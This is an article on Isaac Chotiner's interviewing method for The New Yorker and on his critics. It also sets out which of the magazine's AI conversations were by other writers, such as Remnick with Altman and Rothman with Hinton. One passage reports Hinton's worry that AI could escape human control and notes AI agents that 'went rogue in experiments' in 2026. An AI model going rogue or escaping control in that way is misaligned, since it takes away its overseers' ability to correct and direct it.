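# Isaac Chotiner's New Yorker interviews and artificial intelligence

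## How Isaac Chotiner prepares and conducts an interview

Isaac Chotiner is an American journalist and the principal contributor to "Q. & A.", The New Yorker's series of edited interviews. Georgetown University's short biography, *Isaac Chotiner*, says the series covers politics, media, books, business and technology. Chotiner worked at Washington Monthly and joined The New Republic in 2006 as a reporter-researcher, later running its online books section and then becoming a senior editor. He was also a staff writer at the online magazine Slate, where he hosted the interview podcast "I Have to Ask". Its first episode was *Senator Chuck Schumer*, and the last in Slate's episode list, with the New York Times polling writer Nate Cohn, is dated November 8, 2018. Sources differ on when he moved to The New Yorker. Some give 2018, while *The Interview Assassin* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review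 (CJR) interview with him, gives 2019. On January 16, 2019, David Uberti's *The future of the #SlatePitch in Trump's world*, also in CJR, listed him among the writers Slate had lost to other publications. One guess that would explain both dates is that he agreed to the move in late 2018 and started early the next year.

Most of what is public about Chotiner's method comes from his own accounts. He discussed it with Nawal Arjini in *The Art of the Q&A With The New Yorker's Isaac Chotiner*, which The Nation ran in April 2019, and with Liam Scott of CJR in October 2025. Nearly all the evidence about his preparation is his own description, because printed interviews reveal little of it.

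### Personal and expert interviews

Chotiner divides his interviews into two kinds, though he says the division is rough. People read a personal interview because of who the guest is and what they have done; his examples include Zadie Smith and Henry Kissinger. People read an expert interview for information they would accept from anyone competent. If there were a coup in Pakistan and he interviewed a specialist in Pakistani politics, most readers would have no interest in the specialist and would read the piece as they would a newspaper report on the coup.

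Chotiner made nearly the same distinction in 2019, when he told Arjini that an interview with a novelist should work as a profile in question-and-answer form. He and his editors write the introduction with that in mind. But nobody reading about immigration policy, he said, cares about the expert's personality. He again gave the example of a coup, this time in Turkey. Because he wasn't an expert on the country, he would read enough to put seven reasonably smart questions to someone who was, and would think of himself as "a vessel for the reader".

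Chotiner was interviewing experts before he joined The New Yorker. An archived copy of his New Republic author page, *Isaac Chotiner*, lists a conversation about Assad and ISIS with Robert Ford, a former US ambassador to Syria, between July 2014 opinion pieces on Malcolm Gladwell and Chelsea Clinton's speaking fees. Chotiner thinks the format suits scholars particularly well, according to the description of *Episode 22* of the podcast Digging Hole, on which he was a guest. He told Arjini that authors become more interesting when they talk to somebody who engages with them, which is likely the reason.

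Whether a guest is there as an expert or to account for their own words and actions affects how to read an answer. Another expert can correct an expert's mistake about Pakistan, but a politician's failure to explain her own book is itself newsworthy. Chotiner can also replace a dull expert with a livelier one, whereas nobody could have taken Kissinger's place. He could interview both kinds of guest about artificial intelligence, either the head of a company who has decisions to account for or a researcher who can explain what a system does.

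### From the choice of guest to the recording

Chotiner chooses his guests partly with his editors. In 2019 he said he discussed candidates with a primary editor and took ideas from her and from other editors in meetings. Sometimes he saw a book in a shop and thought he should interview the author. Publicists also sent him more e-mails than he could answer. He looks for experts with an interesting take, and does not consider fame enough reason for a personal interview. He finds Chief Justice John Roberts interesting in several ways, but told CJR that Supreme Court justices do not say anything interesting in interviews.

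Chotiner then prepares by reading. When Scott asked what makes a good Q. & A., Chotiner put research first, and said he had a lot of time to research most of the interviews he feels good about. He thinks research also shows in the best work of other interviewers, and mentioned old interviews in the Paris Review and Playboy and David Marchese's current ones for the New York Times Magazine.

Chotiner uses his research to write a list of questions, worded roughly as he plans to ask them. Some interviews follow the list closely. All of them go in directions he did not expect, but he likes to have a rubric. He told Arjini that before interviewing a politician with a history of dishonest answers, he tries to work out what the dishonest answer will be and how it will mislead. A follow-up question that looks like quick thinking in print may therefore have been in his notes before the interview.

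He also plans the order of his questions. He told CJR that an interview should have the form of a story, with a beginning, middle and end. In news interviews, as in news articles, much of that order is already set, because readers know different amounts and the early questions have to help those who know least. He understands that people may tire of the pattern and says he has no great solution. He has more room in longer interviews with a writer or a celebrity, where he tries to raise themes he can return to.

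Chotiner sometimes saves unwelcome questions for later in the interview, because a guest who dislikes the opening may hang up. He has to judge in advance whether a guest is likely to do that. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, hung up on him.

When an interview is not in person, Chotiner conducts it from home or from a coffee shop with room at the back to pace, though he has to stay at the screen if he has too many notes. He always tries to make jokes at the start. He does not much expect guests to find them funny, but he thinks people open up when he shows some vulnerability. When the subject is Gaza or Syria, he does not joke about it. A sceptic could say the jokes disarm people he is about to embarrass, and his account does not rule that out, though he presents joking as a habit with guests in general.

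The last step is editing. Chotiner complained to Arjini that many interviews elsewhere felt so edited that they no longer resembled a real conversation. He credited his own editors with pushing him to keep his interviews closer to one, which he considered more honest and more interesting. He did not say how much of a conversation they cut.

### The gotcha question

A gotcha question confronts a guest with a past statement, a contradiction or a double standard. People mostly use the word as a complaint, but Chotiner told CJR that he does not find it insulting. He understands the complaint to be that it is unfair to raise what a person said before or to point out hypocrisy. He responds that he interviews public figures, who should have to answer for things, and that the worst that can happen to them is having to say they would rather not answer. He also finds contradictions intellectually interesting.

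The second half of that defence is weaker than the first, because refusing to answer looks bad in print. The first half, the appeal to public responsibility, is broader than the one he made in 2019, when he tied the duty to challenge a guest to the guest's power and said he owed tougher questions to a politician making policy than to a novelist. The difference may only reflect looser phrasing in a short conversation. In any case, his practice was already broader than the 2019 principle, since one of his best-known confrontations that year was with a novelist, Bret Easton Ellis.

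When Chotiner confronts a guest with a contradiction, he starts the set-up early in the interview, so that the reader knows why the point is important by the time he presses it. A reader who has only one half of the contradiction in mind will think he is being rude for no reason. He can start early and still hold unwelcome questions back if the set-up is harmless in itself, such as a request that the guest state her position, and the confrontation comes later.

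Chotiner rejects the caricature of the "gotcha journalist", according to the description of Vox Media's *Isaac Chotiner on Confrontation, Curiosity, and Being the 'Interview Assassin'* (2026), an episode of Kara Swisher's podcast. This is consistent with what he told CJR, because he can defend a type of question and still object when people take it for the whole of his work.

### Karine Jean-Pierre on Kamala Harris

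Chotiner's interview with Karine Jean-Pierre, who was White House press secretary under President Joe Biden, came out on October 27, 2025. It was about her book *Independent*, which explains why she left the Democratic Party. She argues that the party's leaders betrayed Biden by pushing him out of the 2024 race after a disastrous debate against Donald Trump. Vice President Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the candidate and lost the election.

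Mediaite's *'I'm Not Sure What You're Saying'* reproduced an early part of the interview. Chotiner begins by asking how the party treated Biden, and Jean-Pierre calls it a betrayal, a campaign to embarrass him and push him out. Chotiner brings up her view that Trump is a threat to democracy and asks what the party leaders were doing, and why. She says they believed Biden needed to step aside. Chotiner says this was because they thought Biden was going to lose, as the polls showed. She objects that nobody knew what would happen. The exchange introduces the premise behind his later question about Harris, that people may want to replace a candidate simply because they expect that candidate to lose.

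Jean-Pierre was also angry at Democrats who had called for an open convention, which she took as an insult to Harris. Yet she wrote in her book, "The truth was, I never really believed Harris could win", as Fox News' *Karine Jean-Pierre reveals she can't 'stomach' Dems in new book* reported. The newsletter marionteniade includes the two questions in which Chotiner asks her about both positions. In the first, he observes that some people opposed Harris's nomination because they did not think she could win, quotes Jean-Pierre's line, and says he is confused about the insult. Jean-Pierre replies that both things should be true and that one proves the other. She says she doubted Harris because of how people treat Black women.

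Two questions later, Chotiner tries again. He says many of those who wanted a different candidate thought that beating Trump mattered most, and he asks why Jean-Pierre attacks them for a doubt about Harris that she shared. She answers that he would understand if he could live her life. She says the trouble went beyond an open primary or a brokered convention. It was also disrespect, because people could not see past Harris being Black and a woman.

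Jean-Pierre can believe without contradiction that Harris would lose and that Democrats treated Harris with contempt, provided the contempt lay in something other than doubting she could win. The commentator behind marionteniade, who thought Jean-Pierre's answers were dreadful, wrote a coherent version of her argument in two sentences: the world does not support Black women in public life, the party's treatment of Harris bore that out, and pessimism was therefore justified. But in these exchanges Jean-Pierre does not address the motive Chotiner suggests for the Democrats who doubted Harris, which is that they wanted to beat Trump. She would have to argue that those Democrats were insincere, or that they should have backed Harris anyway. Chotiner's question therefore exposed a gap in her argument, though a smaller problem than a flat inconsistency.

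Elsewhere in the interview, Chotiner repeated a question, asking Jean-Pierre several times whether Biden could have served until January 2029, according to Fox News' *Karine Jean-Pierre gets pushback for Biden defense while promoting 'Independent'*. She first said it was not her place to say, and then that she had seen nothing to cause her concern. When she protested that Biden was out of the picture, Chotiner replied, as much for the reader as for her, that she had written her book about this and he was not raising it at random.

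### The 85 percent estimate and the limits of the format

Chotiner estimates that 85 percent of his Q. & A.s are "not at all combative". He conducted more than sixty of them in 2023, according to The New Yorker's *The Year in Getting "Chotinered"*. If the estimate held that year, about nine or ten were at least somewhat combative.

The number is his own, and whether an interview is combative is a matter of taste. Arjini agreed in 2019 that most of his interviews were perfectly cordial. The critic Merve Emre, introducing him in Lit Hub's *Isaac Chotiner on Deep Knowledge and Gotcha Interviews*, said that for each gotcha interview there is an expert one. Taken literally, that means a more even split, but she was complimenting him and probably not counting. The combative interviews may also come in clusters. Jewish Insider's *Isaac Chotiner, The New Yorker's interrogator out to trip up Israel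 supporters* (2025), a hostile article, counted six consecutive interviews about Israel and described many of them as contentious. A run like that could account for much of a year's combative interviews without disproving the average.

The need for good English is the one drawback of the Q. & A. format that Chotiner regrets. A reporter can quote two usable sentences from someone who speaks little English in a news story, but a Q. & A. guest has to sustain a whole conversation in English. He told CJR that he had been unable to make interviews work with both Palestinians and Israelis for this reason, and that he feels bad about it. This matters for a series that often deals with foreign wars, because it presumably favours diplomats and academics over people who saw more but speak less English.

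Chotiner's dream guests were Kissinger, who always declined, and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, who hardly gives interviews. Most of the people he does interview, he says, have no idea who he is. He also told CJR that he is not the most amazing reporter and does not want to give opinions all the time, and that interviews let him do some of each. In 2019 he had worried about putting too much of himself into them, saying that this was always a danger and that he sometimes liked to be a robot.

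Chotiner's method barely changed between the two accounts. His pace may have slowed, since Arjini wrote of multiple interviews each week and he did sixty-odd in 2023, little more than one a week. In 2019 his favourites were conversations with novelists whose work he loved, while in 2025 he named as memorable his interviews with the economist Amartya Sen and the former Pakistani leader Imran Khan. He was also more willing to discuss the confrontations in 2025 than he had been with Arjini, when he said he would skip a question about why people respond so strongly to his interviews with "bad men".

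## Which New Yorker interviews about AI are his

Independent sources do not confirm any interview by Chotiner about artificial intelligence. Searches on chatbots, AI hype, extinction risk, jobs and the power of technology companies turn up none, and the main accounts of his career do not mention one. As of March 2026, his Wikipedia article names Jean-Pierre, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the lawyer Alan Dershowitz and Bret Easton Ellis as notable guests. It says he has covered Israel and the Palestinians, European democracy and Trump's presidency at length, but does not mention AI. Nor does AI come up in his CJR interview or among the subjects Merve Emre listed for Lit Hub, which include the war in Ukraine, gerrymandering, genocide denial and deportation.

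Chotiner has also reviewed his own interviews with Tyler Foggatt, the host of The Political Scene, the magazine's politics podcast. For 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, they discussed his conversations about West Bank settlements, Kissinger and India's economic growth, according to The New Yorker. The New Yorker's *Isaac Chotiner Sums Up Politics in 2025* (2025) features his interviews with Jean-Pierre and Sunstein. Sunstein had talked to him about the limits of "big tent" politics and about his own friendship with Kissinger. But a politics podcast might well leave out an interview about AI.

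All this is fairly weak evidence that no such interview exists. Chotiner did more than sixty Q. & A.s in 2023, and these accounts name only a handful of his guests. The series covers technology, so an AI researcher or executive would be an ordinary guest. The magazine's archive or a guest's press page could list such an interview. If he has done one, it is not among those he is known for. His interviews on other subjects don't show what he thinks about AI.

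Readers can easily credit Chotiner with a colleague's work because the magazine's podcast pages list articles by several writers together. For example, the reading list for The New Yorker's *Elon Musk’s A.I.-Driven Government Coup* (2025) includes Chotiner's "Make South Africa Great Again?", but the article there on Musk and AI is by Kyle Chayka, who was also the guest. According to MIT's *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), John Cassidy wrote the magazine's March 2026 piece on an essay about AI and work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. Evan Osnos, sitting in for the usual host, led the conversation about technology companies' power in The New Yorker Radio Hour's *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump’s America*.

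### David Remnick with Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio

David Remnick, the magazine's editor, is the usual host, and several of its best-known AI conversations are his. He interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In The New Yorker's *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Altman described AI as a tool that streamlines human work and speeds up science. He also told Remnick that somebody who believed none of the "sci-fi stories" could "still be freaked out about the level of change" and how quickly it would come. Altman accepted that people could reasonably fear disruption, but he didn't say whether he believed any of the sci-fi stories himself. In its summary, the magazine is a little skeptical of this concession, writing that he "claims to empathize" with people's concerns.

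Altman was right that the pace of change would frighten people. In November 2026, The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* described a year of constant talk of job loss and economic collapse, in which opposition to data centers had become a key issue in the midterm elections.

The New Yorker's later, much longer article about Altman was not Chotiner's work either. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote the 16,000-word piece, which ran under a headline about whether Altman could be trusted. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the article's account of how Altman sells OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders.

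Remnick interviewed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on The New Yorker Radio Hour for a program on the promise and danger of AI. He introduced Bengio by describing his scientific work. Bengio had worked since the 1980s and 1990s on neural networks, software loosely modeled on the brain, when most scientists thought the approach would fail. The approach led to advances in voice recognition and robotics, and in 2018 Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and another colleague.

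An introduction like this gives listeners good reason to trust Bengio on how neural networks work, but less reason to trust anyone's forecast of the dangers, since the third winner, Yann LeCun, has publicly dismissed the fear that AI will take over.

### Joshua Rothman with Geoffrey Hinton

Joshua Rothman, then the magazine's ideas editor, interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 for a profile. The New Yorker Radio Hour broadcast part of the conversation as *Geoffrey Hinton*, which opens with Hinton's short explanation of the brain, which he says is all one needs to know. A neuron receives "pings" from other neurons, gives each a certain strength, and sends its own ping if the total is large enough. Artificial neural networks borrow this idea, using numbers for the strengths, and learn by adjusting those numbers.

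Hinton mainly argued that people need to constrain AI so that it does not escape human control, though he was not sure they could. According to The New Yorker, he called himself "a kind of latecomer" to worrying about the risks. The episode's title quotes him as saying it is "far too late" to stop AI, which is compatible with wanting limits on it.

Evidence since then has made Hinton's fear of AI escaping human control for good less hypothetical. The New Yorker Radio Hour listed AI agents that "went rogue in experiments" among the events of 2026. Misbehavior in an experiment is still far from a permanent loss of control.

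Nieman Storyboard reported that Rothman prepared for his profile of Hinton by reading histories of AI, an oral history of neural networks and a textbook on deep learning, and by taking an online course in linear algebra. Chotiner described doing much less reading for an expert interview about a coup, but a profile required Rothman to explain the science himself.

### Remnick on Nvidia and on the events of 2026

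Remnick has also interviewed other journalists about the industry. In The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, he spoke with Stephen Witt, who had profiled Nvidia and its co-founder Jensen Huang for the magazine. Remnick opened by arguing that the Nvidia story was less about business than about whether the United States or China would build the technology of the future. Rothman appeared on the same program, this time as a guest, to talk about taking AI seriously.

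The November 2026 conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, was the same kind of interview. Roose had just published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book about the race to build artificial superintelligence. He and Remnick discussed the year's events, including a spy scandal at AI's most critical hardware supplier and the stock-market debut of Anthropic, which had grown in three years from a small startup into one of the world's largest companies. In Chotiner's terms this was an expert interview, because Roose was explaining other people's decisions. Altman had made some of those decisions, so he was the sort of guest suited to a personal interview.

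## What readers and critics say, and what an interview can show

Most published responses to Chotiner's interviews are about the ones that went badly for the guest, and in several, the writer asks why anyone still talks to him. In *Why Do People Talk to Isaac Chotiner?* (2022), the political scientist Daniel Drezner suggested several reasons. He wrote it after John Mearsheimer spoke to Chotiner again nine months into Russia's war in Ukraine, this time about Vladimir Putin's ambitions. Mearsheimer is an international relations scholar known for the theory that states must seek as much power as they can get because no government stands above them.

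Drezner thought the interview was a disaster. In his view, Mearsheimer had a weak command of the facts, contradicted himself several times and refused to comment on his meeting with Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. But two months earlier, Drezner had watched regional experts contradict Mearsheimer at a conference and had concluded that there was little value in exploring Mearsheimer's thinking further. His judgment of Mearsheimer's grasp of the facts therefore rests as much on his own knowledge of the field as on anything Chotiner drew out.

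### Why guests agree to talk

Drezner's first explanation for why people agree to be interviewed, which he called the most banal, is that many of Chotiner's interviews are informative, so a guest may expect to be treated like an expert witness. He also suggested that contrarians want to reach the magazine's liberal readers or enjoy attention of any kind, and that others may not take Chotiner seriously as an opponent after surviving decades of hostile colleagues. Finally, he suggested age and intellectual vanity. Merve Emre also pointed to vanity, telling Lit Hub she suspects that each guest expects to be the one who finally beats him.

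Chotiner's own explanation is less dramatic. He told CJR that most guests have never heard of him, because journalists read bylines and most other people don't. He also thinks people love to talk, as he had already said on the Longform podcast, where he added that people in and around politics have strong views and like to express them.

Mearsheimer had been interviewed by Chotiner before and seemed to Drezner keenly aware of the risks, so ignorance cannot explain why he agreed. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation for Karine Jean-Pierre, whose job had been to deal with reporters. Drezner's banal answer is probably the best one. If Chotiner is right that 85 percent of his interviews are not combative, a guest who looks up a few and agrees to an interview is not being foolish. A scholar with an unpopular theory may also sincerely consider himself the expert on the subject, and discover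 only during the call that Chotiner wants him to account for his own statements.

If the vanity theory is even partly right, readers can learn less from the confrontational interviews. Overconfident people would be more likely to accept them than cautious people with the same opinions. Mearsheimer's poor performance would then be fairly weak evidence against his theory, because somebody else might have defended it better.

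### Whether gotcha questions are fair

Guests have complained strongly about unfairness. *Hanging up on the New Yorker* (2019), a post on the conservative blog Power Line, reproduced the end of Chotiner's interview with Michael Oren, the former Israeli ambassador who hung up on him. Oren accused Chotiner of taking his words out of context and having no interest in his answers. He called the questions hostile and ill-informed, and asked Chotiner several times to withdraw the interview. Chotiner denied taking anything out of context and offered to move on to other questions. The magazine published the interview anyway, including Oren's requests to withdraw it. Victor Davis Hanson, a classicist whom Chotiner had interviewed earlier that year, called him a "snarky performance artist, not a journalist" in an email to the blog.

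Oren's case tests Chotiner's reply that public figures should answer for their words but can always decline a question. Oren stopped talking, but he could not take back what he had already said, and his refusal became part of the story. The freedom to decline therefore protects a guest much less than Chotiner implies. The magazine was still right to publish, because if guests could withdraw interviews that went badly, readers would see only the ones that went well.

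A fair question can also do a guest much more harm than the awkwardness of declining to answer it. In 2023 David Marchese of the New York Times asked Jann Wenner, a founder of Rolling Stone, why his book of interviews with rock "masters" included only white men. Wenner suggested that the women and performers of color he might have chosen were not articulate enough. The Rock & Roll Hall of Fame Foundation then removed him from its board, CJR reported. Marchese's question was fair, and Wenner alone was responsible for his answer.

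A milder objection came from the veteran television journalist Ted Koppel, who had interviewed his friend Henry Kissinger around Kissinger's hundredth birthday. Outside the Beltway's *Chotiner Eviscerates Koppel on Kissinger* quotes the exchange at length. Koppel says he will leave it to others to judge whether Kissinger's responsibilities justified the suffering he caused. Chotiner recalls an earlier interview in which Koppel had left that question to Kissinger and "his Maker", and asks whether it isn't a question for journalists. Koppel replies that hard questions are sometimes right, but sometimes an interviewer should ease up a little. Chotiner disagrees when the interviewee is a public, political figure, whatever their age.

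Chotiner is more persuasive here than Koppel, since the people Kissinger's policies harmed were shown no special consideration for the occasion. Marchese gives a better general defense of hard questions than either of them. He told CJR that asking someone questions that aren't always easy shows them the most respect, because it means taking them seriously. But he avoids interviews meant only to expose what he considers bad thinking in someone who probably isn't open to criticism. Marchese was describing his own preferences and did not mention Chotiner, but this is a more serious objection to some of Chotiner's confrontations than anything Oren or Hanson said. Chotiner could answer that he asks on behalf of readers, who may change their minds even if the guest never will.

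A parody, Current Affairs' *Isaac Chotiner Interviews Historical Figures* (2019), shows another limit of the technique. Its fictional Chotiner catches Henry VIII blaming the executioner for Anne Boleyn's death and Thomas Jefferson falling back on the definition of "men". But Attila the Hun cheerfully admits to everything, and Chotiner can only say that he finds this refreshing. The magazine meant the piece as praise, but the joke about Attila is also a fair criticism, because a gotcha question tests whether a guest is consistent, and a consistent person can still be wrong or even monstrous.

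### Cass Sunstein on liberalism, Kissinger and the Supreme Court

Chotiner's 2025 interview with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein shows what the format does well. Sunstein's book *On Liberalism* defines liberalism so broadly that it includes Ronald Reagan and the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Why Did Cass Sunstein Think Sitting for an Interview with Isaac Chotiner* (Dorf on Law, 2025), the law professor Michael Dorf describes the technique as confronting Sunstein with his own words and then asking, in effect, whether he really means them. Chotiner points out that Sunstein counts human rights among liberal commitments, and asks how Reagan's policy in Latin America fits. Sunstein concedes that Chotiner is right to press him, then singles out freedom, pluralism and the rule of law as the essentials. He says people can believe in human rights while disagreeing about what they include.

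Readers can see from the printed exchange alone that Sunstein has conceded something. The exchange is excellent evidence of what he said and how he defended it when Chotiner raised an obvious difficulty. It does not settle whether Reagan was a liberal, which depends mostly on how one defines the term.

Chotiner then asks Sunstein how he reconciles human rights with his friendship with Kissinger. Sunstein tells a story about Kissinger coming to the party for his book on Star Wars. Dorf counts four more questions and three deflections before Sunstein concedes that he perhaps should have looked into why so many people consider Kissinger a war criminal.

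Dorf checked some facts that Chotiner could not check during the interview. He found no sign that Sunstein and Kissinger were friends before 2014, and he noted that Sunstein was only 16 in 1970. Sunstein therefore almost certainly befriended Kissinger long after the accusations were well known. That makes the friendship harder to excuse than if Sunstein had learned about an old friend's past.

Dorf also questioned Sunstein's defense of Justice Samuel Alito. Sunstein had argued that it would be very hard to find an opinion in which Alito sides with Trump because "the President is the law". Dorf replied that an illiberal judge would hardly write that. He pointed to Sunstein's own research, which examined thousands of case outcomes to learn what drives judges' decisions. Dorf argued only that Sunstein had given poor evidence that Alito is not illiberal. He did not claim to know that Alito is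 illiberal, and he allowed that Sunstein might point to better evidence in other circumstances.

That last concession applies to nearly all of Chotiner's confrontations. He has had time to prepare, while his guest has to answer on the spot. When a guest defends a view badly, readers learn only that the guest had no good answer ready, though one may exist.

### Factual claims and forecasts

Alan Dershowitz, the Harvard law professor who defended Trump at his first impeachment trial, told Chotiner in July 2022 that people on Martha's Vineyard were shunning him. According to Mediaite's *5 Entertaining Moments from Alan Dershowitz’s Grievance-Ridden New Yorker Interview*, he said the library in Chilmark, a town of 917 people, had stopped inviting him to speak. He said its first excuse was that his crowds were too big. Chotiner asked him to imagine Ed Sullivan giving the Beatles that excuse, and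 Dershowitz agreed it was ridiculous.

The joke is funny, but Chotiner's defense of gotcha questions does not apply to it. He was not asking Dershowitz to answer for anything, and Dershowitz seems not to have noticed the sarcasm. The joke also doesn't help readers learn why the library stopped inviting Dershowitz.

Parker Molloy praised the interview in The Present Age's *Isaac Chotiner's Alan Dershowitz Q&A is the blueprint for "cancel culture" coverage*, and faulted newspapers for relying on a single source when they cover such complaints. A Q. & A. normally has only one guest too, so the difference must lie in what the magazine does besides asking questions. A post on the community site MetaFilter, *Larry David did not respond to a request for comment* (2022), noted that The New Yorker's fact-checkers had been unable to confirm Dershowitz's claims. Knowing this helps readers decide how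 much weight to put on his account, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

Some of Dershowitz's claims have weaker support than others. He says the comedian Larry David called him disgusting in a shop, so he is a witness to it, though not a neutral one. He also told Chotiner about a letter from a stranger who said people had beaten him up for reading one of Dershowitz's books. Readers have only Dershowitz's retelling of that letter, so the interview is rather poor evidence that the beating happened, though it is very good evidence that Dershowitz feels persecuted.

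An interview can't settle Chotiner's own factual claims either, and readers who want to know whether they're true have to check his sources. He suggested that Koppel might have asked Kissinger about helping to sabotage the Paris peace talks before the 1968 election, which prolonged the Vietnam War. Koppel said he did not know this to be true and doubted that Chotiner did. Chotiner cited several biographers, but Koppel was unmoved and they changed the subject. A bracketed note in the printed version presents the sabotage as fact. The note helps readers who have never heard of the episode, but Koppel presumably had no chance to respond to it.

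Forecasts are harder to judge, because nobody can check them on the day of the interview. Readers commenting on Drezner's newsletter later were still arguing over whether Russia or Ukraine was winning the war. If Mearsheimer contradicted himself about Putin, at least one of his statements was wrong, but we can't tell from the contradiction which one. The same would be true if Chotiner reminded the head of an AI company that they had once made a very different prediction about when machines would outperform people. The guest might be evading the question, or might have learned something since.

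### Editing, sharing and the choice of guest

Sunstein's last words to Chotiner were that he wouldn't complain if they went "light on the Kissinger part", since it could dwarf everything else. The magazine ended the interview with that request. Dorf thought, correctly, that this ending called extra attention to Kissinger, but the editors may not have moved anything. Sunstein was asking about a subject they had just discussed, so Kissinger probably came last in the conversation too. Chotiner often saves unwelcome questions until late, so the order may owe more to his planning than to the editing. The editors did choose to keep a remark that many publications would have cut as small talk.

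The New Yorker tells readers that it edits these conversations for length and clarity, but they cannot see what it removed, so a deflection may seem more abrupt in print than it was on the phone. Hanson had good reason to complain, and in his e-mail he attacked Chotiner's character but did not say that the magazine had misquoted him, which is mildly reassuring.

Sunstein was right that Kissinger would overshadow everything else. The headline of Elizabeth Lopatto's Verge article about the interview mentioned both Kissinger and Star Wars. Dave Karpf, another commentator, observed that most of the online discussion was about the ending, but he found an earlier passage more revealing. In it, Chotiner asks why Sunstein wrote about liberalism under threat without discussing the threats. Sunstein answers that it is partly a matter of temperament, and that talking about the President makes him grumpy.

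Karpf chose the better passage. Sunstein is the best available source on why he left Trump out of his book, and his answer affects how anyone should read the book. The story about the party is mostly embarrassing. People who saw only the shared excerpts would have learned much more about Sunstein's social life than about his argument. Mediaite similarly reduced a long interview with Dershowitz to five entertaining moments.

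Sharing also gives people a false idea of how an interviewer usually works. Marchese estimated that 15 to 25 of his 130 to 150 interviews for the New York Times Magazine had real tension in them. That is between 10 and 19 percent, and Chotiner puts his own figure at 15 percent. Marchese worried that publicists gave those few interviews too much weight and that this would make celebrities harder to book. If the same thing happens to Chotiner, the cautious guests will drop out first, and his reputation for confrontation will become more accurate.

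Chotiner doubts that readers agree about who comes off badly. He told CJR that in a contentious political interview, people tend to think that whoever shares their politics made the other person look silly. Power Line's support for Oren fits that theory, but James Joyner's Outside the Beltway post does not. Joyner thinks better of Kissinger than Chotiner does and sympathized with Koppel for going easy on him, yet he found Koppel badly unprepared for obvious questions. One of Joyner's commenters thought Koppel came out of the interview little worse off.
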